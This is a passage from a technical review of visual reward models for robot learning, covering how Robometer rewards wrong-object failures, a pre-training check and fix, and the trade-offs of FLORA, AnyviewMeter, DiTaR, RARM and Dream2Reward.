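where r̄_c is the mean reward of that outcome under the initial policy and r̄ is the mean over all its executions. An outcome therefore becomes more common when its mean reward exceeds the overall mean, even if another outcome scores higher still.

In the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The next table applies the formula with β = 2, chosen only for illustration. The mean for other failures is calculated from the remaining figures.

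| Outcome | Initial share | Mean score | Share after weak training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 20% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.61 | 16% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 64% |

Both kinds of drawer opening become more common because they score above an average that the many other failures pull down.

When optimisation is strong, β is small and the highest scores dominate the exponential. If most of those scores come from wrong-object failures, these failures can displace successes too. Luo and colleagues saw this in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an unchanged policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 while successes fell from 12 to 4, so the problem was visible in the success rate.

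LIV, the image-and-text similarity model, produced a similar result when the robot had to stack a red cube while a blue one stood nearby. In all four runs trained on LIV's score, the robot stacked the wrong object more often and succeeded less often. Training on the true outcome instead brought successes to between 51 and 63 out of 64, but LIV's average score fell as the policies learned the task.

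The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. The researchers also trained the second starting policy with rewards from a small classifier, which had itself been trained on simulator success labels. Reweighting the initial executions predicted that success would rise by 33.3 points, but it rose by 15.9. Training a full policy also creates new behaviour that reweighting old executions cannot describe.

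### When the decoy stands in the favoured position

The stacking task shows how an object's position can determine what a policy learns. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. In the hardest version, the decoy was almost the same red. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. In one scene, it took the cube from the first position in 74 per cent of its stacks, and after the researchers swapped the two cubes, it took the cube from that same position in 78 per cent.

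The relevant comparison is therefore different from the one in the drawer task. If the policy shifts its preference from one position to the other, stacks of the target replace stacks of the decoy, or the reverse. A wrong-object stack competes with a correct stack, and it should become more common only if it scores higher than the correct one. These are Robometer's mean scores for the starting policy's stacks with the near-red decoy:

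| Stacked cube | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Taking either cube from the second position added 0.15 to 0.18 to the score, while stacking the correct cube added only 0.03 to 0.06. When the decoy was in the second position, a wrong stack scored 0.67 and a correct one 0.55, so the rule predicts more wrong stacks. When the cubes swapped places, a correct stack scored 0.73 and a wrong one 0.52, so the rule predicts fewer wrong stacks.

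Luo and colleagues made both predictions before training, and both were right. When the decoy was in the second position, wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent over three Robometer runs. When the target was there instead, they fell from 18 per cent to zero and task success reached 88 per cent. Training on the true outcome removed wrong-object stacks in both arrangements, so the position did not make the task impossible to learn.

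In a third arrangement, the target stood in the first position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube at only 0.12 or 0.17, depending on position. The starting policy had largely the same position preference for both colours, so the researchers combined the scores for the two colours and predicted no increase in wrong-object stacks. The rule would have predicted more of them with the near-red decoy if the policy had handled each colour separately. Wrong-object stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero.

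It is unknown why Robometer gives higher scores when the stacked cube comes from the second position. Taking a cube from there leaves the other cube in the first position, so the final images also differ in where the remaining cube sits. All the scored images came from one camera position, so the scores might depend on the cube's position on the table or its position in the image. Filming the same executions from another side would help separate the two.

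### A check before training

Engineers can apply the rule before training because it needs only executions of the initial policy. They label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score it with the proposed reward. They then compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the executions they compete with. If the wrong-object mean is higher, training will probably make such failures more common.

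Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 executions for this check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If no simulator is available, a person can label the videos. The check also gives a warning on real images: in the starting policy's 120 trials on the real arm, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher on average (0.59) than successes (0.34), with an average of 0.10 across all trials.

Its predictions were correct in all nine studies in which the researchers trained full policies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. This is encouraging, but the nine studies cover only two tasks, and several share the same starting policy.

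The result also depends on choosing the right comparison. In the stacking arrangement with the target in the second position, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52 on average, and all executions scored 0.34. Comparing against all executions, as in the drawer task, would have given a false alarm. The researchers avoided this because swapping the cubes had shown them how the policy chose. The check also needs some wrong-object failures to score, so it can't give a warning about a mistake the initial policy never makes.

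If the check gives a warning, training for less time doesn't solve the problem. With the second drawer policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success also rose, so stopping early would have reduced both the failures and the successes.

### Putting the other objects back

The researchers' fix removes the reward for moving an object that the instruction doesn't name. After each execution, they restore the simulator state for each of the eight images that Robometer receives, return every unnamed object to its initial position, and render the images again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new images show the robot moving but the drawer staying in place. The mean score for wrong-object failures then drops from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of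 0.27, while successes still average 0.61.

On the drawer task, training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had produced 69 per cent wrong stacks, three runs ended with no wrong stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies. Success rates were about the same.

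Rendering the images again without moving any objects back still produced 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 executions, so the second rendering alone does not explain the improvement. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. Training on that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

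The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs the simulator's state and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It therefore gives the reward model information that the model had failed to extract for itself. It may also be unsuitable for tasks where the robot must first move an unnamed obstacle, because putting the obstacle back would undo a necessary step.

### Failure to identify the object, or memorised pixels?

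A model might reward the wrong drawer because the camera hides which drawer has opened, because the model has memorised images of successful openings, or because it doesn't connect the words "middle drawer" with the correct drawer. Re-rendering the images with the unnamed drawers in their initial positions sharply lowered the scores of wrong-object failures. The upper drawer's movement was therefore visible and affected the score, which largely rules out the first explanation.

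To test the third explanation, Luo and colleagues kept the images of 3,584 drawer executions and changed only the instruction. The table gives Robometer's mean success probability.

| Instruction | Middle drawer opened (success) | Upper drawer opened (wrong-object failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
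| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's scores depend on the kind of task, and they drop sharply when the instruction mentions a cup. But it scores executions that opened the middle drawer higher when the instruction names the top or bottom drawer than when it names the middle one. RoboReward-8B has the same weakness. When the instruction names the top drawer, it gives 4.91 out of 5 to executions that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

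Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one does not fix the reward, because wrong-object failures then score higher on average than successes. The average difference is 0.679 − 0.747 = −0.068 for successes and 0.619 − 0.602 = +0.017 for wrong-object failures.

This is good evidence that both models fail to identify the named drawer, but not that they memorised pixels. The researchers used both models as released, without training them on demonstrations of these scenes, and a memorised image can't explain why the score stays high when the instruction names a different drawer. A learned shortcut could explain the high score. If most training videos of the instruction "open the drawer" show only one drawer moving, a model can fit its labels by checking whether any drawer has opened.

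The stacking results are more mixed. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube, so it could use colour when the difference was large. With the near-red decoy, it may have had trouble both telling the cubes apart and matching the words to one of them. It also favoured one position, which is a separate error that concerns the visible layout, but nobody varied the training images to test whether they caused it.

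Tests with unrelated tasks can miss this weakness. Liang and colleagues paired videos of successful executions with instructions for other tasks, and found that Robometer favoured the matching pairs more strongly than competing models did. A model can do well on such a test by recognising the action or the objects present, without identifying which of two drawers the instruction means.

In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) obtained a weaker result for Robometer when matching 20 videos to 20 instructions. They rescaled the scores so that each video and each instruction had a total weight of 1, then measured the average weight on the correct pairs. Chance would give 0.05. Robometer reached 0.149, and their own method, which uses the probability that a general model answers "True" when asked whether the task is complete, reached 0.420. The size of this gap depends partly on how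 they converted two different kinds of score into weights. On a separate set of 279 successful and failed attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.930 for detecting success, so a model can detect success well but match videos to instructions only weakly.

Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on recordings of the same action performed on another object in the same scene. Robometer's training already included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but those came from different tasks and did not necessarily show a neighbouring drawer or cube. Luo and colleagues did not train a reward model on the recordings they recommend, so it is unknown how many would be needed, or whether a model that learned to distinguish drawers would also distinguish cubes.

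## Which designs keep a reward stable across positions and viewpoints, and at what cost?

The re-rendered reward in the drawer task removed irrelevant movement from the images, but it needed the simulator's state. On a real robot, designers have to get a similar effect from the cameras. FLORA replaces the image with the positions of tracked points. AnyviewMeter keeps the image and adds the camera's position and direction. DiTaR compresses the video and is meant to discard whatever the task doesn't depend on. RARM and the newer Dream2Reward compare the robot's motion with a recorded or predicted success.

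### Replacing pixels with tracked points

FLORA begins with a few regions of the image, such as the gripper, the object and its target. A person marks them once per type of task in a reference image, or an object detector finds them. At the start of each new episode, the vision network DINOv2 finds the same regions in the first frame by matching local image features. Xu and colleagues chose this over running the detector again, which they describe as computationally demanding and unreliable when the objects look different. A tracking network, TAPIP3D, then follows points in each region and estimates their 3D positions.

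FLORA next expresses all the points relative to the objects instead of the camera. If the camera moves, the coordinates of every point change from p to Rp + t, where R is a rotation and t a displacement. The distance between any two points stays the same:

‖(Rp + t) − (Rq + t)‖ = ‖p − q‖

When the object moves, the reward depends only on the gripper's position relative to the object, as in the state-based reward. Both results assume exact positions, so errors in estimated depth still affect the score.

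Relative coordinates don't rule out every shortcut. In the earlier invented example, a gripper at column u approached a cube at column c from 200 pixels away. The rule 1 + (u − c)/200 uses only relative position and fits every label. It still correctly gives a successful reach a score of 1 after the cube moves, but it gives 1.5 to a gripper that stops 100 pixels past the cube. The rule 1 − |u − c|/200 also fits every label, but gives that gripper 0.5. The demonstrations contain no overshoot, so they can't show which rule is right.

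### A program instead of a network

In FLORA, a language model, GPT-4.1, makes this choice by writing a short program. The program takes the current and initial positions of the points, and returns a progress score φ and the current stage of the task. For pulling a lever, it might contain these two rules, with invented numbers:

- While the gripper is more than 3 cm from the lever, φ is 0.4 times the share of the initial distance that the gripper has covered.
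- Once the gripper is closer, φ is 0.4 plus 0.6 times the share of the required rotation that the lever has completed.

A gripper that misses the lever can't score above 0.4, even though no demonstration showed a miss.

The language model proposes several programs with initial guesses for numbers such as the 3 cm. Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values, then tunes those numbers on three of the five demonstrations. It maximises a weighted sum of three quantities:

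- the share of frames in which the program reports the right stage
- the rank correlation between φ and elapsed time
- the share of steps in which γφ(s′) − φ(s) is not negative

The language model revises the programs that also do well on the other two demonstrations, using their scores and plots of φ. GPT-4.1 also labels the stages, with an average accuracy of 84.7 per cent.

Tuning the numbers raised the third quantity more than revising the programs did. On the lever task, that quantity was 0.58 for the best unoptimised program, 0.67 with revision alone, 0.91 with tuning alone and 0.94 with both.

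None of the three quantities uses a failed execution, and a reward based only on elapsed time would score well on the last two. FLORA's ability to recognise failures must therefore come largely from the kind of program that a language model tends to write.

### What FLORA's ablations support

Xu and colleagues removed or changed parts of FLORA and repeated the tests on eight Meta-World tasks. The last two columns give the results after the 40 cm position shift.

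| Version | Process alignment | Reward rank | Process alignment, shifted | Reward rank, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLORA | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Without object-centred coordinates | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 2D tracker instead of 3D | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Ten demonstrations instead of five | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Removing FLORA's object-centred coordinates made little difference in familiar positions but lowered reward rank by 0.10 in shifted ones, where they are meant to help. Even with them, FLORA's reward rank falls sharply when positions shift, so they don't solve the problem.

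Xu and colleagues write that 2D tracking worsens the ranking of executions under a position shift, but they report a slightly higher ranking score with the 2D tracker (0.59) than with the 3D one (0.57). Process alignment did fall under the shift, from 0.85 to 0.74. The 3D tracker also improved reward rank in familiar positions. In theory, its main advantage is that moving the camera changes distances in the image but not distances in space. The ablation kept the camera fixed, so it didn't test this.

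In the earlier lever-pulling test, FLORA depended heavily on varied demonstrations. Its reward rank under the position shift was 0.71 when the demonstrations covered half the range, but fell to 0.17 when they covered an eighth. The search probably missed the problem because the two demonstrations held back for checking came from the same narrow range as the other three, so a program that worked only in that range would have passed. These figures cover a single task, but they suggest that a designer should spread five demonstrations out before recording more.

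### What potential-based shaping guarantees

FLORA uses its score φ as the potential in potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They proved that this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for any function φ. They also proved that any other reward added for moving between states may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

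This is useful when φ may be wrong. If the camera moves and φ becomes meaningless, the robot loses its guidance, but the best policy is still the one that earns the most sparse reward. The sparse reward has to be right, though. In the real-robot experiments by Xu and colleagues, it came from a classifier. A classifier that reads camera images can make the same kinds of error as any other visual reward, and shaping doesn't correct them.

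The guarantee also needs a condition on how episodes end. As shown earlier, the added terms reduce to the discounted final potential minus the starting one, and the final potential depends on where the robot finishes. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the usual remedy, which is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. An example with invented numbers shows what can happen otherwise. A robot can hover beside the target, where φ = 0.9, until time runs out. Or it can attempt the placement, which succeeds 40 per cent of the time (φ = 1 and a sparse reward of 1) and otherwise drops the object (φ = 0). Leaving out discounting and the starting potential, which is the same for both, the expected returns are:

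| | Hover | Attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shaped, final potential kept | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Shaped, final potential set to zero | 0 | 0.4 |

Keeping the final potential makes hovering the better choice, which is the behaviour that shaping was supposed to prevent.

FLORA adds a second potential to the standard formula. Xu and colleagues found that training with ordinary shaping was unstable on two multi-stage tasks. They attribute this to what they call potential collapse: a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the end finishes with a low φ, so its return is almost the same as that of a robot that never grasped anything. They therefore divide the range of φ into K equal levels and keep a counter m of the highest level reached so far. With Ψ(m) as the sum of the bonuses for those levels, the full reward is

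r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)

With five levels worth 0.2 each, a robot that raises φ to 0.85 has passed four, and Ψ stays at 0.8 even if the robot then drops the object. Training became more stable and needed less data.

The counter's dependence on the past as well as the present state is not a problem in itself. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that potentials can depend on the history of visited states without losing the guarantee.

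The end of the episode is again the problem. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the final potential is zero and only the goal earns sparse reward, every episode that misses the goal has the same return. A dropped object and an untouched one then again earn the same return. If the milestones keep their value at the end, the two returns differ, but the best policy can change. Xu and colleagues define the return over an endless discounted task, in which the final term shrinks to zero. For attempts that stop after a fixed time, the guarantee depends on how the learning algorithm treats the stop, so their claim that the design eliminates reward hacking by construction is too strong.

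Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only which policy is best, not how long a robot needs to find it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping that uses φ as its initial estimate of how good each state is. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct, and a bad guess takes longer to correct. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from navigation, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal and lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, the best forward step earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5 because the potential jumps to zero. The shaping rewards cancel over whole episodes, but the learner has to learn this from experience.

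A required backward step causes a similar delay in FLORA. When a peg jams in its hole, the robot has to pull it out partway and try another angle. Suppose this lowers φ from 0.8 to 0.6 and the next attempt restores it. With γ = 0.99, the reward is −0.206 for the withdrawal and 0.192 for the next attempt, so the robot regains most of the lost reward, but only if it tries again. The milestone counter doesn't help, since it never goes down. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward discourages such recoveries. They also note that when a task's steps can be done in several orders, as when attaching the four legs of a table, demonstrations in one order lead to a score that discourages the others.

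### Telling the model where the camera is

AnyviewMeter leaves the model to interpret the image but adds information that the pixels lack. Tu and colleagues divide each image into an 8-by-8 grid. For every cell, they use the camera's calibration to calculate the line in space along which that part of the scene lies. Six numbers describe the line: its direction d and its moment

m = c × d

where c is the position of the camera. The length of m is the line's distance from the origin of the coordinate system. If a camera that points straight at the origin slides 10 cm sideways without turning, d stays the same for the central line and the length of m goes from 0 to 0.1.

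A small network turns these numbers into a vector and adds it to the image features. The network's output starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged ROBOMETER model. In three of the transformer's later layers, the two-camera version also uses the lines to help determine which parts of the two images to relate.

This might help with the earlier example of the pushed cube, where the same push moved the cube down the image for one camera and up for another. A model with access to the camera's angle can treat both movements as the same push.

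With one camera, the ray inputs reduced the error on PickCube by 27 per cent for familiar angles, 15 per cent for edge angles, 14 per cent for far angles and 21 per cent for narrow views. The baseline was ROBOMETER without rays, fine-tuned for the same number of steps on the same images. The gain was largest at familiar angles, so the rays improved general accuracy more than they helped with new viewpoints. PickCube is also a poor test of extrapolation, because the baseline was already as accurate from far cameras as from familiar ones. The baseline's error grew with angle on PushCube and PegInsertionSide, but Tu and colleagues report the single-camera comparison only for PickCube.

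A second camera helped much more. AnyviewMeter processes both cameras' frames together in one sequence. In ROBOMETER's usual arrangement, each part of a sequence can use information only from earlier parts, so camera B's frame could use camera A's frame from the same moment but not the reverse. AnyviewMeter lets frames from the same moment use information from each other, while still blocking information from later frames. It also prevents each frame from using its own progress estimate, so that it has to use the other camera's. On StackCube, the new arrangement raised the error from 0.052 to 0.079 without this last restriction, but lowered it to 0.045 with it.

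The next table compares the error of AnyviewMeter with that of a simpler method, which scores the two views separately and averages the scores. In each pair of views, one camera was at a far angle and the other at a fixed standard position.

| Task | Separate scores, averaged | AnyviewMeter |
|---|---|---|
| PickCube | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| PushCube | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| StackCube | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| PegInsertionSide | 0.076 | 0.031 |

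Very little of this gain comes from the rays. On PickCube, the image-only joint model described earlier had an error of 0.037. Adding rays only to the image features raised the error to 0.040, although the same change had helped with a single camera. The error fell to 0.034 only when rays were added in both places. A designer who can't calibrate the cameras could therefore keep most of the benefit, provided the second camera shows what the first one misses.

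On the three real-robot tasks described earlier, AnyviewMeter's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.103 for a fine-tuned ROBOMETER that also used both cameras. The labels came from elapsed time and all the demonstrations were successful, so this result provides little evidence about recognising failures. Tu and colleagues have not trained a policy with AnyviewMeter's scores or tested the effect of calibration errors, which could be important if someone bumps a camera.

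### Separating relevant from irrelevant variation

DiTaR doesn't need the camera's position because it is designed to remove the camera's influence from the representation. The constraining sets of Żołna and colleagues had a similar purpose, but the designer had to pick images that carried no information about the task. DiTaR uses the written instruction instead.

Li and colleagues start with a pretrained video network that turns a five-frame clip into two sets of features, V₀ for the start of the clip and V₁ for what follows. Training then has two stages:

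1. An encoder compresses the clip into a small code, z_irr. A decoder has to reconstruct V₁ from V₀, z_irr and the instruction. Since the instruction already conveys what the task is, the limited space in z_irr should go to other visual details.
2. The researchers freeze both networks and take the instruction away from the decoder. A new encoder produces a second code, z_rel, to fill the gap. To reconstruct V₁ as well as before, it has to recover from the video what the instruction had supplied.

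The reward uses only z_rel. Another network predicts z_rel from the preceding frames and the instruction, and the score is exp(−e), where e is the squared error of that prediction. If e falls from 0.7 to 0.2 over the four steps that the reward compares, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.82 and the reward is 0.32.

This scheme treats information as relevant if the instruction helps to predict it, which isn't quite the same as whether it affects success. The instruction "open the drawer" doesn't specify where the handle is or whether the gripper is 1 cm or 4 cm from it, so such details could end up in z_irr along with the camera angle. The prediction network receives these details in the preceding frames, but its target may not include them. A reward made insensitive to camera angle in this way might also become less sensitive to small errors in position. Li and colleagues did not test moved objects,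 so it is unknown whether this happens.

Their main ablation replaced the two stages with one encoder that only learned to reconstruct video. This lowered average success on Meta-World and cut the share of tasks ending with at least 80 per cent success from 91.7 to 58.3 per cent. Policies also took nearly twice as long on average to reach 80 per cent success. The ablated encoder lacked both the second stage and the instruction, so the absence of either could explain the worse results. Testing a single-stage encoder that received the instruction would help to separate the two effects.

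That comparison measured policies in familiar scenes. Li and colleagues did not repeat the camera and lighting tests with the ablated encoder, so they have not shown that the two-stage design is what makes DiTaR's score steadier when the camera turns. They do show groups of clips in which different robots, seen from different viewpoints, pick up or place objects, and the clips within each group have very similar codes. A good separation would produce such groups, but you can't tell from a few selected groups how often clips of the same action get very different codes.

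Li and colleagues consider the limited range of viewpoints in DiTaR's training videos a weakness, and expect that more varied views would help.

### Comparing the robot with a successful motion

RARM needs one successful recording of the task. Yang and colleagues train its network to compare pairs of five-frame clips, using ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles. The network learns to give a pair a high score if both clips come from the same part of a video, and a low score if they come from different parts or different videos, or if one is the same part played backwards. They crop and recolour the clips at random so that the network relies less on framing and lighting.

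When the robot acts, RARM compares its latest clip with every clip in the recording and uses the position of the best match as the estimate of progress. RARM accepts the match only if its score is within 0.5 of the best score that the matched clip gets when compared with the recording itself. For example, if that best score is 2.0, RARM accepts a match that scores 1.7 but not one that scores 1.2. The robot earns a reward of 1 each time an accepted match is further along in the recording than any before it.

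This handles a backward step better than FLORA does. RARM keeps the highest progress so far, so a robot loses no reward when it withdraws a jammed peg. It also loses none when it drops an object, and earns none for picking it up again. RARM's rewards are one-time bonuses that lack the form Ng and colleagues require. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such bonuses can't accumulate through repetition but can still change which behaviour a robot prefers.

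In one comparison of a successful and a failed attempt at folding a shirt, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the confidence check, and about 1.9 times as much without it. After 90 training attempts on a real two-armed robot, the policy trained with RARM succeeded at the folding task in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 9 for ROBOMETER and 7 for a sparse reward.

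Yang and colleagues tested several kinds of shift, but none involved training with a camera that had physically moved. They tested viewpoint by digitally warping the frames of one successful folding attempt, as if the camera had tilted and turned, and RARM's estimate stayed close to a straight line. Warping a flat picture can't hide one object behind another or shift near objects relative to distant ones, so it leaves out much of what a moved camera does. The evidence on changed objects is better. On a Meta-World pulling task, policies learned about as well when the recording showed an object of a different colour, shape and texture, or when a video generator made the recording from a single picture and an instruction.

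They also pushed the robot's arm aside partway through LIBERO tasks. The table gives the success rates of policies trained with each reward.

| Reward | No push | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARM | 95.6% | 90.9% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
| ROBOMETER | 48.8% | 40.5% | 34.7% | 23.7% |

RARM's policies did better at every distance, but a 20 cm push roughly halved the success rate of both sets of policies. At that distance, RARM's advantage comes from its higher success rate without a push rather than from resisting the push better.

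Yang and colleagues expect RARM to become less reliable after large changes of viewpoint, scene or robot. It may also not detect small differences in contact or grip. Tasks that repeat a motion, such as turning a light bulb, are also hard because each turn looks like the last and can match several points in the recording. A single recording also doesn't cover other ways of doing the task.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, replace the recording with a prediction. Their model learns from successful robot recordings and from videos of people handling objects. Given the instruction and the last four frames before a movement, it predicts how the image features would change over the next half second if the task were going well. Call this predicted change v and the actual change u. The main part of the score is

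s = cos(u, v) · exp(−|log(‖v‖ / ‖u‖)|)

where the cosine compares the directions of the two changes and the exponential compares their sizes. A further penalty subtracts 0.3 times the shortfall of the exponential from 1. If the robot moves in nearly the right direction (cosine 0.8) but twice as far as predicted, the size term is 0.5. The score is then 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. A movement of the right size in the opposite direction scores −1, and a robot that stands still scores about −0.3.

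The score depends on the latest change, so a gripper earns nothing just for being near the goal. A backward step need not score badly if the model predicts it. In one real recording, the score rose again when the robot recovered from a missed grasp.

The reward may tolerate a new camera, because the prediction and the actual change come from the same view, and subtracting one frame's features from another's may cancel part of the fixed background. Zhang and colleagues tested neither a moved camera nor moved objects. They do prove that if the prediction v is off by ε, the main score changes by at most 3ε/M, where M is the smallest size that v can have with or without the error. This limits the harm from a slightly wrong prediction, but it doesn't show how large an error a new viewpoint would cause. The limit is also weak for small movements, because M is then small. With M = 0.5, an error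 of 0.1 could change the score by as much as 0.6.

On 400 recordings of four real tasks, Dream2Reward separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for ROBOMETER. Without the instruction, its value fell to 0.80. These figures are less impressive than they look. Of the 234 successes, 200 were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a robot policy. A score that only distinguished the human demonstrations from the policy's attempts would reach

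(200 × 1 + 34 × 0.5) / 234 = 0.93

Comparing the policy's own 34 successes with its 166 failures would avoid the problem.

The policy results are more informative. Zhang and colleagues scored the same recordings with each reward model, trained a network on each model's scores to guide an existing policy, and ran 200 trials per reward. The policy succeeded 34 times without guidance, 45 with Robo-Dopamine, 56 with ROBOMETER and 69 with Dream2Reward. Dream2Reward's improvement over the unguided policy is too large to be chance, but its lead over ROBOMETER could be chance.

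### The price of each design

The designs require different setup work, and the differences matter most when the task or camera changes often.

| Design | Needed for a new task | Needed when the camera moves | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORA | Five varied demonstrations; about a minute to specify the objects | A clear view of the tracked objects | 1 to 8 hours of search per task |
| AnyviewMeter | 420 training executions in simulation, or 50 to 200 recorded demonstrations on a real robot | New calibration | About 3.6 hours on one graphics processor per simulated task |
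| DiTaR | An instruction and a sparse success signal | Nothing by design | About 240 processor-hours, once |
| RARM | One successful recording | Possibly a new recording | Under 10 milliseconds per frame |
| Dream2Reward | An instruction | Nothing by design, but untested | Ten prediction steps per score |

FLORA needs few demonstrations but a long search for each task, so it suits a laboratory that will reuse one task in many arrangements. For a hundred tasks, the search would take 100 to 800 hours. The amount of training DiTaR needs doesn't grow with the number of tasks in the same way, although Li and colleagues chose the weight of its reward separately for each task.

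Occlusion affects all of these designs, and only AnyviewMeter's second camera adds evidence that the first one lacks. When the gripper covers the object, FLORA has no visible points to follow and its score may degrade. RARM can withhold its reward, which avoids rewarding a false match but leaves the robot without guidance until the object reappears. Xu and colleagues suggest adding touch or joint sensors, and Yang and colleagues suggest depth or touch. Such sensors could detect contact that no camera shows, but they would add hardware, and visual rewards were attractive because they needed only one camera.
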